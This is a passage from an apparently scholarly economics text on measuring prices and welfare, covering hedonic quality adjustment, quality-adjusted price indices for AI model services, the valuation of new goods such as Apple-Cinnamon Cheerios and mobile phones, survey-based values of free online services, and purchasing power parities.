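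Goods with reliable prices are hard to find. Argente and colleagues looked for categories whose share of spending falls by about as much as σ predicts when their measured price rises. Only 11 of 212 qualified, including lotteries, package tours, motorcycles and tax preparation. An index built from these rose 1.08 percentage points a year faster between 1959 and 2019 than a close approximation to the official consumption index. With looser criteria, the difference drops to about 0.3 points. Using these indices instead would cut the growth factor of real consumption over the 60 years by between a sixth and nearly a half.

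Missed improvements make official inflation too high, so an error in the opposite direction must have another source. Argente and colleagues point to new products that statisticians leave out or put in the wrong category, which distorts the weights. They argue that adjusting prices for quality without correcting the weights can make the total error larger. They note that after statisticians began adjusting 28 categories for quality in the 1990s, demand in those categories fell further below what measured prices would predict. Excessive quality adjustments would produce the same pattern, but they assume in their model that adjustments are never excessive.

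The formula also assumes homothetic tastes, meaning that getting richer does not by itself change the share of spending that goes to each category. If people take more package tours because they are richer, the rise in that category's share will look like inflation in the other categories.

Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, reach the opposite result with shop-scanner records of food and a few other products, including headphones, memory cards and boys' jeans. In their preferred method, which follows Pakes, they estimate a new hedonic regression every quarter. To allow for unrecorded features, they use the part of each item's price that the recorded features don't explain to help predict its next price change. Their index averages the spending shares of both periods, an approach similar to the Fisher index. Depending on the product, it rises 0.9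 to 6.2 percentage points a year more slowly than a traditional Laspeyres index.

They also tried indices that, like Argente's, infer quality from spending. One that allows the appeal of existing products to change was 3.2 to 12.4 points below the Laspeyres index, but the result depended heavily on how long a product had to be on sale before it counted as established. With the simplest definition, inflation often came out implausibly low. Argente and colleagues used a related model and household purchases from the same data company, but relied on the 2 percent of barcodes that behaved as the model predicts. They found inflation 0.75 points a year higher than a conventional index showed. Inferring quality from spending avoids the problem of describing products, but requires deciding which products' demand has not changed, and that decision can determine whether the correction raises or lowers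 measured inflation.

### When the characteristics themselves change

Hedonic regressions have the advantage that readers can see what data went into them and where they can't produce an estimate. Sears left weights out of its catalogues from 1929 to 1933, so Gordon has no yearly estimates for that period. In 1946 none of the dresses in his sample used a high-grade fabric, and the regression for 1946–47 has no value for silk. A quarter of the 1955 dresses had zippers, but none of the 1914 dresses did, so there is no 1914 price for the feature.

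Chaining avoids some of this problem. Consecutive catalogues share most characteristics, so each short comparison can be sound even when the first and last catalogues share few. But chaining can't account for a new characteristic when it first appears. Room air conditioners entered the Sears catalogue in 1952 and the official index in 1964. A regression that starts in 1952 can track the fall in the price of cooling a room from then on. It has no 1951 price for comparison, so it omits whatever people gained when they could first buy an air conditioner.

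## The price of AI services when quality itself is an estimate

Statisticians have to estimate how capable an AI model is from test scores, whereas Gordon's assistants could see in a photograph whether a dress had a belt. A quality-adjusted price for AI therefore depends on how statisticians turn those scores into a scale.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute builds such an index for models that write text and computer code. Software developers rent these models over the internet and pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Zhu gathered 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and estimated the models' capability from 4,605 scores on 64 tests, or benchmarks.

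### Why new models carry the fall

Suppose that two models, A and B, keep the same prices from one year to the next, while a third, C, goes on sale in the second year:

| Model | Capability | Price per million tokens, year 0 | Price per million tokens, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 3 | $2 | $2 |
| C | 4 | not on sale | $2 |

A matched-model index compares the prices of A and B with their own earlier prices and shows no change. But in year 0 an extra point of capability doubled the price, so a model as good as C would have cost about $4. C now costs $2. A hedonic index, which estimates what quality is worth, picks up some of that saving. The matched-model index will include C from year 2, but will only track changes in C's own price.

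The real market looks similar. Between January 2025 and July 2026, Zhu's matched-model indices fell by 0.07 a year in the logarithm of price, or 7 percent. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, or 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89 in the logarithm. Over the full 18 months, the matched-model indices fell by about 10 percent and the hedonic index by more than half.

The regression behind the hedonic index splits each change into two parts:

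change in quality-adjusted log price = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Here β is the price premium for more capable models. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while their rising capability, valued at β, was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year. The entire fall comes from better models being released at prices close to those of the models they surpassed.

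The fall in the index also came in jumps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. In the three months with the largest movements, models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. As with computers, matching misses the price cuts that come with new models.

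One month can matter a great deal in such a short series. The first version of the paper reported a fall of 0.73 a year through August 2026. The August prices came from a different source, and the median price change was zero among the 203 models priced in both July and August. Zhu concluded that the August drop reflected the new source and ended the series in July.

### A ranking is not a ruler

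To place models on one scale, Zhu fits this equation to every score:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d) + error

In the equation, s is the share of the available marks a model earns, θ is its capability, d is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Zhu fixes a at 1 and d at 0. Judged on that test alone, a model with half the answers right has a capability of 0, one with 73 percent has 1, and one with 88 percent has 2. The equation makes those two steps equal, whereas the scores alone only rank the three models.

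Ten of the tests link older models to newer ones, and Zhu calls these tests anchors. Six of them, including GPQA Diamond, look suspect because models from different years do better or worse on them than their overall capability would predict. Leaked test questions in the training data could produce this pattern, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Comparing models released before and after a test's publication would be a more direct check, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because nearly every model is newer than the test.

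Zhu then estimated the scale again without the six. The ranking of the 496 models in the comparison hardly moved, with a correlation of 0.998 between old and new. The index moved a lot. The table gives the annual fall in log price, with 95 percent intervals:

| Treatment of errors in estimated capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's range of uncertainty | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
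| Imprecise estimates pulled towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The first row uses the method Zhu chose in advance. Random draws add noise unrelated to price, which makes the premium for capability look smaller than it is. In the second row, each uncertain estimate is pulled towards the average for models that arrived in the same month. Dropping the six tests lowers the annual rate by 0.17 in the first row, with an interval that includes zero, by 0.40 in the second and by 0.51 in the third.

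The three models from the earlier example show how this can happen. Suppose questions from one test had leaked into A's training data and made A look better than it was. Dropping that test lowers A's capability from 2 to 1 and leaves B at 3 and C at 4. The ranking stays the same, but two points now separate A from B, so the price doubles every two points and rises by a factor of only 1.41 per point. The estimated year-0 price of a model like C drops from $4 to $2.83. Its actual price of $2 is then a saving of 29 percent instead of 50 percent, or half as large in logs.

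Something very similar happened in Zhu's data. Treating the estimates as exact, average capability rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without the six. But removing the six lowered the median premium for one standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.48 in log price. A scale can rank every model correctly and still give the wrong distances between them, and a hedonic index depends on those distances.

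We can't tell from the data which column of the table is right. The audit that flagged the six tests also supplied the list of tests to remove, so the slower rates don't confirm that the tests were faulty. In all six cells the central estimate is between 4.7 and 12.3 times the matched-model rate, which is good evidence that matching misses most of the fall. The size of the fall is much less certain, because the central estimates range from 29 to 59 percent a year and two of the six intervals include zero.

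The same difficulty now arises in the debate about official inflation. American consumer prices for software and accessories had fallen by about 5 percent a year for 25 years, then rose at an annual rate of 73 percent between November 2025 and March 2026. By May they were 14.5 percent higher than a year before, the fastest rise since the series began in 1977, according to the Richmond Fed. The official index follows matched items and makes no explicit adjustment for quality. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) asked how much of the jump might be an error.

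Barbarino and colleagues first removed flash drives and other blank media, which are part of the consumer price index for this category but not part of the spending that the index is applied to. That reduced the rate from 73 to 52 percent. They then compared successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 117 test results and found an average improvement of 39.4 percent. The rate would be 22 percent if a quarter of that improvement reached consumer software, and 1 percent if half did. They present these figures as illustrations and say that the tests probably give an upper limit on the gain in quality.

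Even the 39.4 percent depends on a choice of scale. A score that rises from 10 to 20 percent has improved by 100 percent, and one that rises from 80 to 90 percent by 12.5 percent. The two steps are equal on Zhu's scale. The second step is much larger if we measure the proportional drop in mistakes, because it halves them. None of these three calculations measures what the improvement is worth to someone working on a spreadsheet.

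The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), which compiles American GDP, announced a new software price index for its September 2026 revision. The new index combines the consumer index with producer prices for game publishing and hosting services. This corrects the mix of products, but the announced change does not adjust for AI quality.

### The price of a finished task

Developers pay by the token, but they want a finished piece of work. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens to reason through a problem, the work costs 50 percent more.

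Zhu therefore multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used to complete a fixed set of tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. About two-thirds of the observations use a count made later, and the figures don't reflect any change in how wordy a model was after its release.

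One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year, another rises by 0.79, and the version Zhu chose in advance falls by 0.48. The versions cover different months, and every interval includes zero. The first version of the paper reported a result per task, and Zhu has withdrawn it.

Finished work may still have become cheaper. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They track the cheapest combination of model and settings that reaches each level. Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models in those combinations, too few to test their estimate.

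### An industry that grew 24-fold in a year

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how much AI the United States produces by dividing spending by a price index. They start from the electricity that data centres use, work out how many hours the chips ran, and value those hours at rental prices. The result is $219 billion of AI computing in 2025, up 142 percent in a year. Because they lack data on how the computing is used, they assume that half goes to training and research and half to running models for users.

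For the half that serves users, the estimate tracks the cheapest model in each performance band on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token at a given performance falls by about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. Answers also get about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer falls 16-fold. Spending rises 2.4-fold, so it buys about 39 times as much. Training output, adjusted for more efficient methods, grows about ninefold. Together, the two halves give growth of 2,271 percent in 2025, or roughly 24-fold.

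Nearly all of this growth depends on the price index. If we replace Korinek and McKelvey's 97 percent price decline with Zhu's 40 percent and change nothing else, the output that serves users grows by about 83 percent a year instead of 39-fold. The periods differ, but the gap probably comes mainly from which models count. Zhu gives every listing equal weight, including models that hardly anyone uses, while Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest. When Zhu weighted prices by the tokens people bought, for 56 models with usage records in 2025, the hedonic index fell by 95 percent a year (3.07 log points), close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure. But the index for those models fell by 86 percent (1.94 log points) even without weights, so they aren't typical of the whole market.

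Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP" by imagining that the whole industry sits on an island. The island sells AI services and invests in new models, and it imports electricity and labour. Its GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, or 744-fold after adjustment for quality.

Growth that fast makes it hard to say how large the industry is in constant prices. At 2023 prices, the AI GDP of 2025 is $31 trillion, about as much as the American economy. At 2025 prices, the AI GDP of 2023 is only $340 million, although it was worth $42 billion at the time. These figures are like the estimate that a modern household's electric light would have taken ten years of work to buy at 1800 prices. They follow from the arithmetic, but buyers in 2023 would not have spent $31 trillion on AI.

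Official GDP shows little of this, partly because it counts only final goods and services. When a law firm pays for an AI model, the payment is one of the firm's costs, so a better model raises GDP only if the firm sells more legal work, or better work whose improvement the price index captures. Falling prices also keep the industry small in money terms. For decades computer chips improved enormously while their share of the economy stayed modest, because each generation cost so much less per unit of performance. When households buy AI directly, official price indices largely miss the gain in quality.

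Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the improvement would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed directly into final goods. They call this an upper bound, and they don't claim that today's errors are large enough to matter for headline GDP. They expect that to change if AI replaces workers on a large scale, since buyers would then compare its price with a wage instead of with the price of last year's model.

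The economist Timothy Taylor, of the blog Conversable Economist, objects that capability is not the same as value to users. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and much less beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

The objection is strong because a firm that spent $1,000 on AI in 2023, and wants only the same work done now, can save at most $1,000, however far the price falls. Any larger gain has to come from new uses. Their value depends on the firm's customers and its other costs, and no test of the model can measure it. The 24-fold growth is best read as an estimate of how much more the industry can do at a given level of performance.

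### Which statistics would reveal a transformation

Better price indices would still leave out much of what AI might change. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, compare the problem with the arrival of steam power. If statisticians had kept tables of what each industry bought and sold, the tables would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system. To capture that, they would have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

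They look for modern equivalents of those counts. Some of their main proposals are:

| What may change | What current statistics record | What would show the change |
|---|---|---|
| How firms use AI | Whether they use it, or software spending as a whole | The value and type of AI services they buy |
| Work within a job | The number of people in each occupation | Surveys of tasks, and of the time and tools each takes |
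| How production is organised | A general rise in productivity | The time needed to finish a product, and audits of how work flows |
| The quality of services | Costs or revenue | Results, such as the accuracy of diagnoses |
| Work that moves from firms to households | Lower market output | Records of how people spend time at home |

A newspaper illustrates the second row. If AI drafts routine articles and a few editors check them, official figures show fewer journalists, but not that the remaining journalists now do a different job under the same title. In an article for the Taipei Times (2025), Coyle emphasised energy use, shifts in the labour market, data use and the adoption of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Electricity use is the easiest of these to measure, but it shows how much computing takes place, not how much anyone benefits from it.

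Carol Corrado, an economist who has long worked on measuring software and other intangible investment, thinks the existing accounts can measure more than this suggests. In *Review of “Making AI Count”* (Corrado, 2025), she replies that total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, will capture cost savings from AI as it did for earlier technologies. She cites her work with colleagues, which attributes about half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to making and using software. She would add statistics on business functions, such as marketing or research, to show where in a firm AI is used.

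Corrado is right that a list of new indicators can't replace an overall total. A count of AI purchases doesn't measure how much they contribute to growth. But her total depends on the same price indices. If a hospital uses AI to make better diagnoses at the same cost, and the output figures don't account for accuracy, measured productivity doesn't rise.

Measured output can fall while people become better off. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that a rash is harmless, she avoids a visit to the doctor, and measured output includes one fewer consultation. Coyle and Poquiz therefore want much better data on time at work and at home, and Corrado singles out this part of their paper for praise. Minutes have an advantage over test scores because the difference between ten and twenty minutes is the same as between fifty and sixty. A survey could record that a tax return now takes one hour instead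 of five without rating the software's capability, but a separate check would still be needed to confirm that the return was correct.

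## Goods that did not exist before: breakfast cereal, mobile phones and free online services

A survey of how people spend their time can show that software has shortened a job they already did. It is less useful for things they could not do before, such as phoning home from a train. Price indices have a similar difficulty because a new good, such as the air conditioners in the 1952 Sears catalogue, has no earlier price. The index therefore leaves out whatever people gained when the good first went on sale.

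### A price for something nobody could buy

In 1940 the British economist John Hicks suggested a way to fill in the missing price. Someone who can't buy a good is in the same position as someone who faces a price so high that she chooses not to buy it. Hicks therefore proposed using the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good, now called its reservation price. A year later Erwin Rothbarth applied the same idea to wartime rationing by looking for the prices at which people would freely choose the amounts their rations allowed. A good that hasn't been invented yet can be treated as one with a ration of zero.

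Suppose nobody sells oranges in a town in year 0, and in year 1 a shop offers them at $6 a crate. Nobody would pay more than $9, and each 75 cents off that price sells ten more crates, so the shop sells 40. The keenest buyers would have paid nearly $9, so they gain almost $3 a crate, while the last buyers gain almost nothing. The total gain is the area of the triangle below the demand curve and above the price, which is ½ × $3 × 40 = $60. If the town spends $2,400 in total, the gain is 2.5 percent of its spending.

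An ordinary index gives nearly the same answer once it includes the reservation price. The figures here assume that no other price has changed. The Laspeyres price index stays flat, because the town bought no oranges in year 0. The Paasche index falls by 4.8 percent, because the year-1 basket cost $2,400 and would have cost $2,520 with oranges at $9. The Fisher index falls by 2.4 percent, which matches the fall in the true cost of living, since $2,400 with oranges on sale is worth as much to the town as $2,460 without them.

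The weak point is the $9. At a price where nobody buys, there are no sales to record.

### What Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios were worth

Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, used supermarket records to estimate a reservation price for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. The cereal seemed to add almost nothing, because its maker, General Mills, already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios when it launched this one in 1989. American companies introduced about 190 cereals between 1980 and 1992 and soon withdrew half of them, but brands less than ten years old still made up about a quarter of all the cereal people ate.

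Hausman's data cover 137 weeks of cereal sales in seven metropolitan areas, from January 1990 to August 1992. He estimated first how much cereal people buy, then how they divide it among adult, child and family cereals, and finally which brand they choose. Within the family group, he let the degree of competition differ between each pair of brands. The new cereal sold for an average of $3.48 a pound. He estimated its reservation price at $7.14, with a lower confidence limit of $4.75, and the gain to American consumers at $78.1 million a year, or 31 cents a person.

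Hausman then made a rough calculation for all cereals. If new brands have a quarter of the market and their reservation prices are about twice their actual prices, an index that ignores their arrival is about 25 percent too high after ten years. This calculation overstates the bias because it counts the full drop from the reservation price as a gain on every box, as the Paasche index did with the oranges, although most buyers would not have paid that much. His reported sales and market shares imply spending on the new cereal of about $71,000 per city per week, and he estimated the gain at $32,268, or 45 cents per dollar spent. Applying that ratio to a quarter of the market gives a bias of about 11 percent over the decade, or roughly 1 percent a year.

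Hausman also allowed for General Mills raising the prices of its other Cheerios, since some customers who gave up those brands would now switch to the new one. That cut the gain by about 15 percent. In a comment on Hausman's paper, Timothy Bresnahan objected that this calculation holds rival companies' prices fixed. A new competitor normally pushes rivals' prices down, which would benefit consumers.

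Bresnahan's main objection concerned the slope of the demand curve. To learn how buyers respond to prices, Hausman needed price changes caused by costs rather than demand, so he relied on price changes shared by several cities. But a national advertising campaign also moves prices in many cities at once. Sales then rise along with prices, so buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. This makes the estimated demand curve too steep and the estimated gain too large. Bresnahan accepted that Hausman had carefully used the data to determine which cereals were close substitutes, but he found it hard to believe that no campaign or fad had affected demand nationwide.

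Even if the slope is right, the estimate depends on extending the demand curve to a price that no shop has charged. Hausman acknowledges that prices in his data varied by about 50 percent and never came near $7. The National Research Council's *New Goods and New Outlets* (2002), a chapter of *At What Price?*, made this a central objection, because nobody can test assumptions about the curve's shape beyond the range of the data.

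In the orange example, changing the shape of the demand curve can quadruple the total gain. Suppose a 1 percent rise in price always cuts orange sales by 2 percent, however high the price already is. At $6, this curve gives the same sales of 40 crates and the same response to a small price change as the straight line. But under this curve some buyers would pay $50 or even $500 for a crate, so the total gain is $240 instead of $60. No one could tell the two curves apart from experiments with prices near $6.

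Hausman tried a similar curve on his cereal data and got a gain about three times as large as his main estimate. He considered this larger gain unrealistic. For a cautious estimate, he recommends extending the demand curve as a straight line from the observed price. The gain is then half of spending divided by the price elasticity, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. His elasticity for the new cereal is about 2.2, which gives a gain of 23 cents per dollar spent. This is a lower limit if the true curve bends outwards and the elasticity is right, but Bresnahan objected that the elasticity is probably too low.

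Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, adds an argument that does not rely on reservation prices. A company launches a product only if it expects the profits to cover the cost of the launch. If the company sets the most profitable price and the demand curve is a straight line, buyers gain half as much as the company earns before launch costs. On average, consumers should therefore gain at least half of what companies spend on launches. For a cereal in the early 1990s, advertising and promotion cost $20–40 million in the first year, so this reasoning implies that buyers gain at least $10–20 million from that outlay. This supports the claim that new brands have some value, but it does not establish a figure of $78 million every year. Some of the company's profit also comes at the expense of its rivals, so society as a whole may gain less than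 buyers do.

### Fifteen years without mobile phones

American companies began offering mobile phone service in 1983, but the consumer price index (CPI) did not include it until 1998. By the end of 1996, over 40 million subscribers were spending about $24 billion a year on the service, according to NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward*. The official index for telecommunications had risen by 1.02 percent a year since 1988, but Hausman calculated in a 1997 draft that an index including mobile service would have fallen by 1.28 percent a year.

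His estimates of the total gain from mobile phones are much larger than those for cereal, at more than $50 billion in 1994 and $111 billion in 1999. The 1994 figure is about twice what subscribers spent in 1996. If the demand curve is a straight line, a gain twice as large as spending implies a reservation price five times the actual price. A reservation price that high is more plausible for a phone that works in a car than for a third variety of Cheerios.

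The delay caused a second error, because new devices often start expensive and become cheap before statisticians start tracking their prices. In 1978 Americans bought about 400,000 video recorders at an average price above $1,200. By the time video recorders entered the CPI in 1987, annual sales were nearly 12 million and the average price was below $500, so the index missed that entire fall. Adding new goods sooner would correct this error without the need to estimate a reservation price. Early sales at high prices also reveal part of the demand curve that cereal data never show, although people in 1978 had lower incomes and fewer films to watch than people in 1987.

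### Replacing the demand curve with one number

In 1994 the economist Robert Feenstra found a way to include new goods without estimating a separate demand curve for each. He assumed that σ, the elasticity of substitution between goods, is constant. A σ of 2 means that if a good's price rises 1 percent relative to another's, people buy about 2 percent less of it relative to the other.

Suppose that new goods take 10 percent of spending, so the share of the old goods falls from 100 to 90 percent. If people switch readily, a small gain in value for money is enough to explain the shift. If they are reluctant to switch, the new goods must offer a great deal. Feenstra's correction multiplies the price index for the old goods by

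0.9^(1/(σ − 1))

Argente and colleagues used this formula for Greek yogurt, with ordinary yogurt as the old good. The correction also accounts for old goods that disappear at the same time. If those goods made up 4 percent of earlier spending, the formula uses 0.9/0.96 instead of 0.9.

| σ | Price index multiplied by | Extra income with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5% |
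| 2 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 23% |
| 1.1 | 0.35 | 187% |

Under this assumption, the reservation price of every new good is infinite, but the gain is finite as long as σ is above 1, because so few people would buy at very high prices. The method breaks down as σ approaches 1. At exactly 1, people would go on spending a tenth of their budget on the new goods at any price, in ever smaller quantities, and no quantity of other goods could make up for losing them, so the gain is infinite. Small errors in σ matter a great deal when it is close to 1. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.2 changes the multiplier from 0.35 to 0.59, and few data sets are good enough to tell those two values apart.

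Feenstra's method has the advantage of needing only one elasticity and the spending shares. A fully flexible model of demand for 100 products would need about 5,000 numbers. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, compared Feenstra's method with a more flexible model using one shop's sales of frozen juice. They expected Feenstra's method to give a gain not much more than twice as large as the flexible model's, but the gain was about six times as large. The single elasticity was an average over all the juices, and in the flexible model demand for the new varieties was about three times as sensitive to price as that average. People could evidently do without a new juice more easily than Feenstra's method implied. Diewert and Feenstra still think that statistical offices could realistically adopt the simple method, whereas the flexible one would be hard to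 use with most data.

Broda and Weinstein applied a method of this kind to a large part of the American consumer market. Their index, which accounts for products entering and leaving the market, rises 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than one with a fixed set of goods. The frozen juice result suggests that this correction may be too large. Even so, companies replace products so often that many small gains together could matter more than rare, major new products like the mobile phone.

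### The Boskin Commission and its critics

In 1996, a commission of five economists led by Michael Boskin reported to the US Senate that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 points to new products and unmeasured improvements in quality. The rest arose mainly because the CPI did not account for people switching to cheaper goods and shops. The estimate mattered because the government uses the CPI to adjust pensions and tax brackets.

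Later reviews produced somewhat lower estimates. David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd of the Federal Reserve put the bias at about 0.9 points in 2003, and Brent Moulton, a former official at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, put it at 0.85 in 2018. Part of the reduction came from better formulas, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted in the late 1990s. These estimates are for their own time, and Costa's household-budget figures are a reason not to apply any of them to earlier periods.

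The National Research Council panel advised the Bureau not to put estimated reservation prices into the CPI, mainly because the official index needs a method that different economists can repeat with the same result, and none existed. Several members also objected in principle. They thought it an abuse of language to say that the arrival of the birth control pill had lowered the price level, even if it had made people better off. The panel preferred a separate, experimental cost-of-living index. Hausman replied that the Bureau had paid for most of the study, which in his view largely endorsed what the Bureau was already doing.

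The panel was right to leave reservation prices out of the CPI, because the cereal estimates vary so much with the shape of the demand curve. But leaving them out amounts to assuming that a new good's arrival is worth nothing, which hardly anyone believes.

### Asking people what they would give up

Free online services have neither an earlier price nor a current one. Some even reduce measured output, like the chatbot that saves a visit to the doctor. *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2021) gives the example of a free app that guides drivers around traffic jams, so that they buy less petrol. GDP does count the advertising that brings in money for many of these services, but advertisers pay for the number of viewers, not for how much each viewer benefits.

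In 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered 2,885 American Facebook users a choice between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in return for money (*GDP-B*, 2023). Each person saw one of twelve amounts, from $1 to $1,000. So that the choices had real consequences, the researchers carried out the choice of one person in every 200 and checked online that those who took the money stayed off Facebook. According to the curve they fitted to the answers, half of users would give up Facebook for $42.17 a month, or $506 a year.

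GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) adds such amounts to GDP. With 202 million American users, Facebook adds $102 billion to a 2017 GDP of $19.39 trillion. Including it raises annual growth since 2003, before Facebook existed, by about 0.05 percentage points. This version needs no reservation price, because the sum a person demands for giving up a service measures her whole gain from it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also calculate the gain in a second way, treating the $506 as a price and adding a triangle above it. For that they need a reservation price, and they consider three. The gains in the first row of the table follow from their formula:

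| Source of the reservation price | Reservation price, 2003 dollars | Gain per user, 2017 dollars | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the median, as with Hausman's cereal | $780 | $253 | $51 billion |
| Straight line through ten of the twelve offers | $2,152 | $1,143 | $231 billion |
| Straight line through all twelve offers | $8,126 | $5,018 | $1,013 billion |

The total varies twentyfold. The last two rows differ only in whether the line accounts for the $1 and $1,000 offers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the middle row because a few careless answers can distort results at the extremes. Their simpler method, which adds up compensation, is safer because it doesn't use the top of the curve.

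But the simpler method's result depends on using the median rather than the average. More than a fifth of the people offered $1,000 turned it down. If they refused because Facebook was worth more than that to them, that fifth alone brings its average value to at least $200 a month, nearly five times the median. Some may have refused because they distrusted the offer or didn't want the bother. Such answers barely affect the median, but multiplying the median by the number of users doesn't give the total benefit, which depends on the average.

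Newer experiments cover more services and countries. *GDP-B*, a conference presentation (Brynjolfsson 2025), describes a survey of about 40,000 people in 13 countries, run in partnership with Facebook's owner, Meta. The median value of Facebook was $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. Participants also picked the most and least valuable items from short lists of services. Combining those choices with the Facebook figure produced values for ten services totaling $2.5 trillion a year, including $1.29 trillion in the United States. Because every value is scaled to Facebook's, an error of 20 percent in that figure would shift the total by 20 percent.

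A separate American survey, from December 2024 and March 2025, asked roughly 33,000 people to value several hundred goods. In the preliminary results, 24 kinds of digital service were together worth $900 a month, around 18 percent of average income. The median value of access to ChatGPT was $25 a month, similar to that of eating bananas.

### What the answers leave out

Participants valued Facebook more when they really risked losing access than when the question was hypothetical, so the hypothetical answers did not exaggerate its value, even though no money was at stake. This result doesn't show how far off hypothetical answers are for other goods. In hypothetical questions, people valued a year without Facebook at about ten times a month without it, not twelve, which would lower the $506 to about $420.

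Network effects are a harder problem, because each participant considers leaving Facebook while her friends stay. Suppose that ten friends would each demand $40 to leave alone, but would happily go back to phoning one another if they all left together. The survey would measure $400 of benefit, although they would lose almost nothing if the service closed. The survey can also understate the benefit, because a person who leaves makes the network less useful to her friends, and her answer doesn't include their loss. An experiment that removes one user at a time can't show which effect is larger. People also sometimes use a service more than they want to. Brynjolfsson cites research that attributes 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control.

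Adding up separate answers can overstate or understate the total value. Someone might give up online maps for $10 and her phone for $200, but the two together are worth less than $210 to her because losing the phone already means losing the maps she uses on it. For substitutes, the sum is too low. She might want only $5 to give up either of two messaging apps while she has the other, but $50 to give up both. The $900 total allows for substitutes within each category, such as rival map apps, but not for those in different categories, such as social media and news.

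The method fails for some goods. Electricity and running water at home were among the most highly valued items in the American survey, and for many people no sum would make up for losing them permanently. The money value of such a good is then infinite, as it is in Feenstra's formula when σ reaches 1. An infinite value is reasonable in this case, but it makes any total that includes it useless. Smaller changes can still be valued in money, since a household that would never sell its water supply can say how much it would want for a day without it.

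## Comparing countries that consume different things

A good can lack a price because it hasn't been invented yet or because nobody nearby consumes it. Farm labourers in rural Thailand live on rice, while those in Ethiopia may live on teff, a fine grain not sold in Thailand. Deaton and Heston (2010), in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts*, use this pair as an example of a comparison problem that better data can't fix. They note that comparisons between countries become less reliable the more the economies differ, much as historical comparisons do the further back they go. Comparisons between countries are still easier to study, because statisticians can visit both places and record prices.

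Market exchange rates are a poor guide to differences in living standards, because at those rates a haircut costs far less in Delhi than in Dallas. Economists use purchasing power parities (PPPs) instead. If a basket of goods costs $100 in the United States and 1,500 rupees in India, the PPP is 15 rupees to the dollar. Indian GDP per head in 2005 was $797 at market exchange rates and $2,222 at PPP.

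### Identical goods or typical goods

The prices come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), which the World Bank coordinates. The program covered 146 countries in 2005 and 176 in 2021. Price collectors work from lists with precise descriptions, such as a 100-gram tin or jar of Nescafé Classic, or a sleeveless embroidered boubou (a West African robe) in cotton brocade. The ICP groups the items into categories such as rice or beer, calculates an average price for each category, and weights the categories by what each country spends on them. Diewert (2010), in *Comment on Understanding PPPs and PPP Based National Accounts*, names weak data on this spending as one of the three main obstacles to consistent comparisons. The ICP has no spending figures for the items within a category, so in most regions it counts every item equally.

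Deaton and Heston show how averaging price ratios can mislead. Suppose wheat and rice cost the same in one country. In its neighbour, rice has that same price and nearly everyone eats it, but a few shops in the capital sell wheat at four times the price. The geometric average of the two price ratios, 1 for rice and 4 for wheat, is 2, so cereals in the neighbour look twice as expensive as they are for almost everyone who lives there.

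The problem is worst when statisticians link poor regions to rich ones, because they need products sold in both. In 2005 the list of such products included certified Bordeaux, Heineken and a front-loading washing machine, and price collectors in Cameroon found all three. Heineken then counted as much as local lager in Cameroon's beer price, however few people drank it. On that list alone, Cameroon's price level was higher than Hong Kong's. Deaton and Heston remark that this comparison may describe the costs of a Hong Kong businessman posted to Cameroon better than the cost of living there.

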